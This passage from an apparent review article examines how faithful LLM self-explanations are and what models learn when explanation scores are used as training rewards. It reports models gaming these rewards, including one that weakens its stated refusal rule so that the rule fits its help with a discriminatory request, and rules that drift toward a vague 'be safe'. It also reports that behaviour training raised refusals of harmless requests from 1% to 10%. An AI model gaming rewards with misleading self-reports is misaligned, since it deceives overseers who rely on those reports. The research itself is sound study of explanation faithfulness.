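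Nguyen and colleagues also prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another, unless it completely determines the model's output. The explanation above would pass if every applicant in the comparison came from the same branch. SCSuff uses inputs that are likely under the model, which should favour the model. Even so, the model's explanations were generally insufficient, and their scores were only weakly related to its size or accuracy. SCSuff's results agreed with those of targeted tests where both applied.

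A sufficient explanation can still be uninformative. Given the explanation "I approved the loan because she met the requirements," the model might describe only applicants it would approve. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that turn a model's internal state into text and then reconstruct the state from the text. The reconstruction could succeed even if the text were a code that no person could read.

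### Whether explanations help people predict behaviour

The most favourable evidence comes from the observer test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Its score, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement in the observers' predictions that the explanations achieved:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observers predict 700 of 1,000 answers correctly without explanations and 790 with them. The raw gain is 9 percentage points, and the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. If they had predicted 900 correctly without explanations, a gain of only 3 points would also give an NSG of 30%.

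The 18 models' NSG of 11–37% corresponds to raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. The similar questions were real records that differed in at most two features, such as a heart patient's age and type of chest pain. Using real records avoids the unnatural inputs that deletion creates. The results also held when the researchers varied the observers and the prompts. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people guessed a model's answers before and after reading its explanation, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes those results as positive too.

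NSG can't reach 100% if the model sometimes answers the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always predicted the model's most common answer would have had an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% for the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for some of the shortfall from 100%, but not most of it.

An explanation might also help because it describes how any sensible model would decide. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, the replacements had an NSG of 28–33%, compared with 30–36% for the models' own explanations. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. This is good evidence that models have some information about their own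 decisions that other models lack. But explanations from a model with no access to the decision process still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

The results varied widely around these averages by task and model. NSG was 43% for predictions of diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. Explanations misled all five observers in about 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15% for the smallest Qwen model. In predictions of income, changing a person's education or occupation was more likely to produce such failures than changing their sex or race. The researchers conclude that these failures mostly reflect difficulty in describing complex decisions, not attempts to hide bias.

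This also explains how simulatability can score 0.50 in Causal Diagnosticity while NSG is clearly positive. In Zaman and Srivastava's version, the observer predicts the answer to the original question. An explanation that calls Rihanna a researcher and one that calls her a lawyer both lead to the same answer, so their scores tie. The observer's predictions would differ on a new question, such as whether Rihanna is a lawyer.

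### Why the verdicts can differ

Each method uses a different substitute for the model's true reasons, and each substitute lets some false explanations through.

| Method | What it treats as the truth | How a false explanation could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Diagnosticity | The fact that researchers gave the model | It repeats that fact, but the model answered for another reason |
| Clinical study's CFS | Whether removing a cited concept changes the answer | The answer would have changed anyway |
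| ICE | Whether the listed words preserve the prediction better than random words | The way of removing the other words favours the listed ones |
| SCSuff | Whether the output stays the same on other inputs that fit the explanation | It gives away the answer without the reason |
| NSG | Whether observers predict answers to similar questions better | The stated reason usually coincides with the real one |

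Faithfulness criteria can disagree even when none of them is in error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these criteria keeps only the cited features, and another removes them.

In an invented example, a model gives a loan applicant a 90% chance of approval. She has low debts, large savings and a long-held job. One explanation cites her debts and the other cites her savings.

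| What the model receives | Explanation citing debts | Explanation citing savings |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cited feature | 70% | 40% |
| Everything except the cited feature | 80% | 70% |

The explanation about debts scores higher when only the cited feature is kept, because debts alone preserve more of the prediction. When the cited feature is removed instead, the explanation about savings scores higher, because the prediction falls further without savings. Both measurements are correct, and running more trials would not make them agree.

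Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" does not specify how to read an explanation as a claim about the model, so evaluators have to choose a reading and justify it by how the explanation will be used. Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. An applicant may want to know whether paying off her debts would have changed the decision, which requires a test that changes the debts. If an auditor wants to know whether the lender refuses everyone with such debts, the test has to keep the debts fixed and vary the other details of the application.

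## What models learn when these scores are used as rewards

When a developer uses one of these scores as a reward, training moves the model towards whatever raises the score. Many recent experiments use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates several outputs for the same input, and a reward function scores them. Training then makes each output more likely if it beat the group's average and less likely if it fell short. If rᵢ is the reward for output i, the strength of the push depends on

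Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Only differences within the group matter. If all the outputs receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

### Five rewards for one driving model

Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with five different rewards, starting from the same checkpoint each time. The model had already learned to imitate expert drives with written reasoning. For each scene it outputs a description, a justification and a manoeuvre label, then a trajectory for the next six seconds. The rewards were:

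- Trajectory error: the average distance between the planned positions and the expert's, with a minus sign. This reward ignores the text.
- Judge: an off-the-shelf vision-language model rates from 0 to 5 how well the output matches expert reasoning about the same scene.
- ADE-Reason: the model's confidence in its own trajectory has to be higher with the reasoning than without it.
- ADE-Swap: the model's confidence in its trajectory has to be higher after its own reasoning than after reasoning that argues for a different manoeuvre.
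- Pinocchio: a critic model estimates the probability that each of five pairs, such as the label and the trajectory, is consistent. The reward adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, and also counts trajectory error and correct formatting.

Pinocchio's reward uses logarithms, so a single clear failure lowers it sharply. If the critic gives four pairs a probability of 0.95 and the fifth 0.01, the sum of the logarithms is −4.8, compared with −1.8 for five pairs at 0.7.

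The table shows the results on about 20,000 German scenes. All the training scenes came from the United States.

| Reward | Trajectory error | All five pairs consistent | Description fits image | Trajectory fits label | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
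| Judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| ADE-Reason | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| ADE-Swap | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Rewarding only the trajectory raised overall consistency by almost 16 points. Most of this gain came from the pairs that include the trajectory, so the model mainly got better at driving the way its text implied. Its descriptions of the scene barely improved. The judge reward improved the descriptions most, which makes sense because the judge could compare them with the image and a reference description. Pinocchio did best on the pairs that include the trajectory. It was weaker than the judge reward on the pairs that require looking at the image, which are also where the critic makes the most mistakes.

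ADE-Reason made the explanations slightly less consistent than they had been before. Its formula, in the notation used here, is

r = tanh(10 · [log p(a | x, e) − log p(a | x)])

where tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. Nothing in the formula requires e to mean what a reader would take it to mean. Text about keeping the lane could earn a high reward before a right turn, provided that it made the model more confident in the turn. The reward also runs out quickly. If the text makes the whole trajectory 22% more likely, the bracket is 0.2 and the reward is already 0.96, so there is almost nothing left to gain from text that matters more.

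ADE-Reason may also have given the model no incentive to drive well, which would help explain the poor result. The published formulas for ADE-Reason and ADE-Swap contain no term for trajectory error, and the paper does not state whether training added one. ADE-Swap's error is so close to the best result that its training probably did include one.

Gemini wrote the "expert" reasoning that the model first imitated and that the judge used as a reference. It also labelled the 40,000 traces on which Foutter and colleagues trained Pinocchio, and it scored all the consistency results in the table. Pinocchio's 3.9-point lead over the judge reward may therefore come partly from a better fit to Gemini's standards. On American scenes, the lead was only 2.4 points.

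Foutter and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with those of four human annotators on 100 traces. Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the pair and excluding ties. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.52 to 0.83. Gemini was least reliable at judging whether the justification fits the image, where its average κ with individual annotators was 0.39, compared with 0.53 among the annotators.

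This is reasonable agreement for a task on which people also disagree. But the 100 traces came from the critic's training data, half of which contained planted inconsistencies. No one checked Gemini against people on the outputs of the trained models. Training had pushed those outputs towards whatever a critic trained on Gemini's labels accepts, so Gemini's errors would do the most damage there.

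In another test, Gemini added a hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes and then judged whether the reasoning and the trajectory both responded to it. The Pinocchio-trained model succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, which the paper reports as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five scenes compared with three, so the difference could easily be chance.

None of these results shows that a reward made the trajectory depend on the text, since consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient. ADE-Swap comes closest to rewarding such dependence, yet it produced almost the same consistency as rewarding the trajectory alone. It may still have made the trajectory depend more on the text without the consistency scores detecting it. To find out, researchers would have to overwrite the trained models' reasoning, as Manalu and colleagues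 did with other driving models.

### When the judge gives every explanation full marks

A plausibility judge can fail as a reward even if it never prefers a bad explanation to a good one. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, present a system called TraceLift, in which one model (the planner) writes the reasoning and a second model (the executor) uses it to write the answer. Only the planner learns. Its reward is

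r = 0.5 · V + 0.5 · q · u

V is 1 if the executor's answer passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and q is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning, p, minus its success rate without it, p₀.

Suppose a judge gives every trace in a group the same quality score, c. The expected reward is then

0.5 · (1 + c) · p − 0.5 · c · p₀

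Both c and p₀ are the same for every trace in the group, so the traces differ only in p. The judge's score changes the size of the rewards but not their order, and GRPO's normalisation removes the change in size. TraceLift states this as a lemma.

Two invented traces, based on a programming task in the paper, show the effect. The task is to compute Fibonacci numbers.

- Trace A: *Keep the two most recent values and update them in a loop.*
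- Trace B: *Keep the two most recent values and update them in a loop. Calling the function on n − 1 and n − 2 would take just as few steps.*

The second sentence of trace B is false, because the number of calls grows exponentially. But the executor can ignore that sentence and write the loop. Suppose the executor succeeds 90% of the time with either trace and 40% of the time without one, so u is 0.5 for both traces.

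| Quality scores (A, B) | Expected rewards (A, B) | Advantages in a group of two |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.0 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0, 0 |
| 1.0, 0.6 | 0.70, 0.60 | +1, −1 |

Rewards from the first judge don't train the model to stop writing the false sentence. With the second judge, training favours trace A, and normalisation turns a difference of 0.10 into a strong training signal.

Han and colleagues observed this kind of saturation when they used Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, which gave full marks to 573 of 600 traces. They also trained a scoring model on groups of one good trace and several damaged versions of it. On held-out mathematics problems, the model ranked the good trace above a damaged one 99% of the time. This test was fairly easy because the damaged traces came from the same process as those in the training data.

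A Qwen2.5-7B planner trained only on whether the answer passed averaged 52.3% on four programming benchmarks. Adding the saturated judge gave 51.5%, and adding the trained scorer gave 54.9%. The 0.8-point drop with the saturated judge is close to the lemma's prediction of no change, since a constant score should leave the ranking unchanged.

Multiplying the quality score by the uplift, u, prevents polished but useless reasoning from raising the reward. If a trace doesn't help the executor, u is 0 and the quality score adds nothing. If the planner recommends the slow recursive method and the executor's success rate falls, u is negative, and a higher quality score lowers the reward further. When Han and colleagues added the quality score to the reward without multiplying it by the uplift, the average fell to 51.6%.

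ADE-Reason and TraceLift's uplift both compare outcomes with and without the reasoning. ADE-Reason measures whether the reasoning makes the model more confident in its own action, right or wrong. TraceLift measures whether it helps a different model succeed more often, as judged by a test outside both models. This test makes the reward much harder to earn with empty text. However, the reward is for useful reasoning rather than faithful reasoning, so a planner could earn it by writing helpful instructions that have little to do with how it arrived at them.

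### More consistent explanations that read the same

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, trained models on a consistency score that readers cannot assess from the text. Like CC-SHAP, the score compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. CC-SHAP takes more than four minutes per example, so they used LIME, a faster method that also hides parts of the input and records the effect. They ranked the words by their contribution to each and compared the two rankings using Spearman correlation.

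The resulting benchmark, the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, contains about 428,000 explanations for more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions. A model wrote five explanations for each training question. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring explanation to the lowest-scoring one.

For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of common-sense questions, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for the worst of the five explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy hardly changed. Training the model only to imitate the highest-scoring explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the contrast with bad examples seems to have been necessary for the improvement.

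Three people rated the plausibility of 80 explanations. The average rating was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. Admoni and colleagues included these ratings to check whether training had damaged the text, and it evidently had not. The ratings are also weak evidence that plausibility and consistency can change independently. The evidence is weak because the original explanations were already rated close to the maximum and the change in consistency was small.

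The gains carried over to two new datasets, where models trained on one set of questions improved by roughly 10–14% in relative terms. But the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers measured word contributions with a gradient-based method instead of LIME. The two methods ranked the same explanation best out of five only about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would agree equally often. A model trained on the LIME score may have learned to score well on LIME, and it is unclear what else it learned.

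### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) run the training experiment missing from the earlier position paper. They have the model describe how it behaves on a class of inputs and, separately, respond to one of those inputs. They give a higher reward when the description predicts the response, and use this reward to train the descriptions, the behaviour or both.

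Their first test uses 100 imaginary biased coins. The model learned to imitate sequences of flips for every coin, but learned to state the probability of heads for only 50. For 40 of the others, the researchers rewarded the model when its stated probability made its own flips likely. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 gives those flips a log-likelihood of −61.1 and stating 0.5 gives −69.3. The reward is highest when the stated probability matches the share of heads in the model's flips, so the model can't improve its score by sounding convincing.

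On the remaining ten coins, which were not used in this training, the R² between stated and actual frequencies rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always stating the average. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the 40 coins reached 0.62. Ten coins are a small sample, but this is good evidence that a model can learn to report a property of its behaviour without being told the right answer.

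The second test concerns refusals. The model writes a rule for a category of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and a jury of language models decides whether its response to a particular request follows the rule. Training only the rules made them much more informative. An outside model, Gemini, read each rule and wrote requests that the rule implied the model would refuse. The model refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards. On a separate set of 400 borderline requests, the rules' Normalized Simulatability Gain rose from −9% to 81%. The negative starting value means the original rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse.

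Training only the behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard benchmark from 15.0% to 0.5%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, although the paper's abstract reports no substantial increase. The rules remained poor predictors, with a simulatability gain of −29%. Training both together gave intermediate results: a simulatability gain of 66%, a success rate of 3.5% for harmful requests, and refusals of 7% of harmless ones.

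In one example, a model becomes consistent by weakening its rule. A user asks it to read applicants' personal statements and point out minority candidates who might struggle with a university's "traditional values". The original model's rule prohibits content that promotes discrimination, but it agrees to help, so the jury gives it 0. After training on explanations alone, the model still agrees to help, but its rule now prohibits only things like instructions for suicide, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures, so the jury gives it 1.

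The new rule more accurately describes what the model will do, and an auditor who read it would see cause for concern, but a developer who looked only at the consistency score would see a perfect result. The rule also doesn't explain why the model helped with this request, only that nothing on its list prevented it.

Without safeguards, training went further in this direction. Pres and colleagues found that models often drifted towards giving the rule "be safe" for every situation, which fits almost any response. They prevented this by requiring each rule to state what the model will refuse and what it will provide, and by using jurors with conflicting ethical views, who should disagree about vague rules. They also added a reward that discouraged the model from refusing everything. The training data also has to include both requests that the rule says to refuse and requests that it says to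 answer. Qwen3-8B rarely refused anything, so its training contained little that could distinguish a precise rule from a vague one.

The jury's scores also improved on two categories of request left out of training. The researchers did not test requests designed to make the model break its rules.

### Rewarding the disclosure of what changed the answer

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) rewards something closer to a model's reasons for a single decision. It turns the word-insertion test into a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

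In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the sentence says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Because the added word changed the answer, an explanation that mentions the secrecy earns the reward. It would have earned nothing for mentioning it if the answer had stayed the same.

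This reward uses a measured causal effect as its reference, which researchers have to measure again as the model changes. A word that determines one model's answer may not affect another's, so researchers can't write the correct explanations in advance.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and measured the correlation between an inserted word's influence and its mention in the explanation. The correlation rose from near zero to as high as 0.66 on the datasets used in training and as high as 0.69 on other datasets. The researchers also checked whether the models were including the inserted word simply by copying long passages of the question, and report that this did not explain the gains.

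A model could also earn the reward by ignoring every insertion and never mentioning any. This would be an improvement for some insertions, such as a phrase that merely reveals which answer the user prefers. But it can't explain the high correlations, which occur only if some insertions change the answer and the explanations mention those more often than the rest.

In an additional experiment, the researchers used supervised training to teach the models to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to above 0.66, but the models still rarely mentioned the influential words when they explained their answers. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information to write a better one.

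The training generalised less well to other kinds of influence. Cheah and colleagues used random words in some training runs and phrases that reveal the user's opinion in others. Llama improved somewhat on user opinions after training on random words, but not the other way round, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A developer could use this method to make a model disclose a known kind of influence, but shouldn't assume that it will then disclose one that the training didn't cover. The reward depends only on whether the explanation mentions the word, so an explanation could mention that Jordan worked secretly, misdescribe how that affected the answer, and still receive the full reward.
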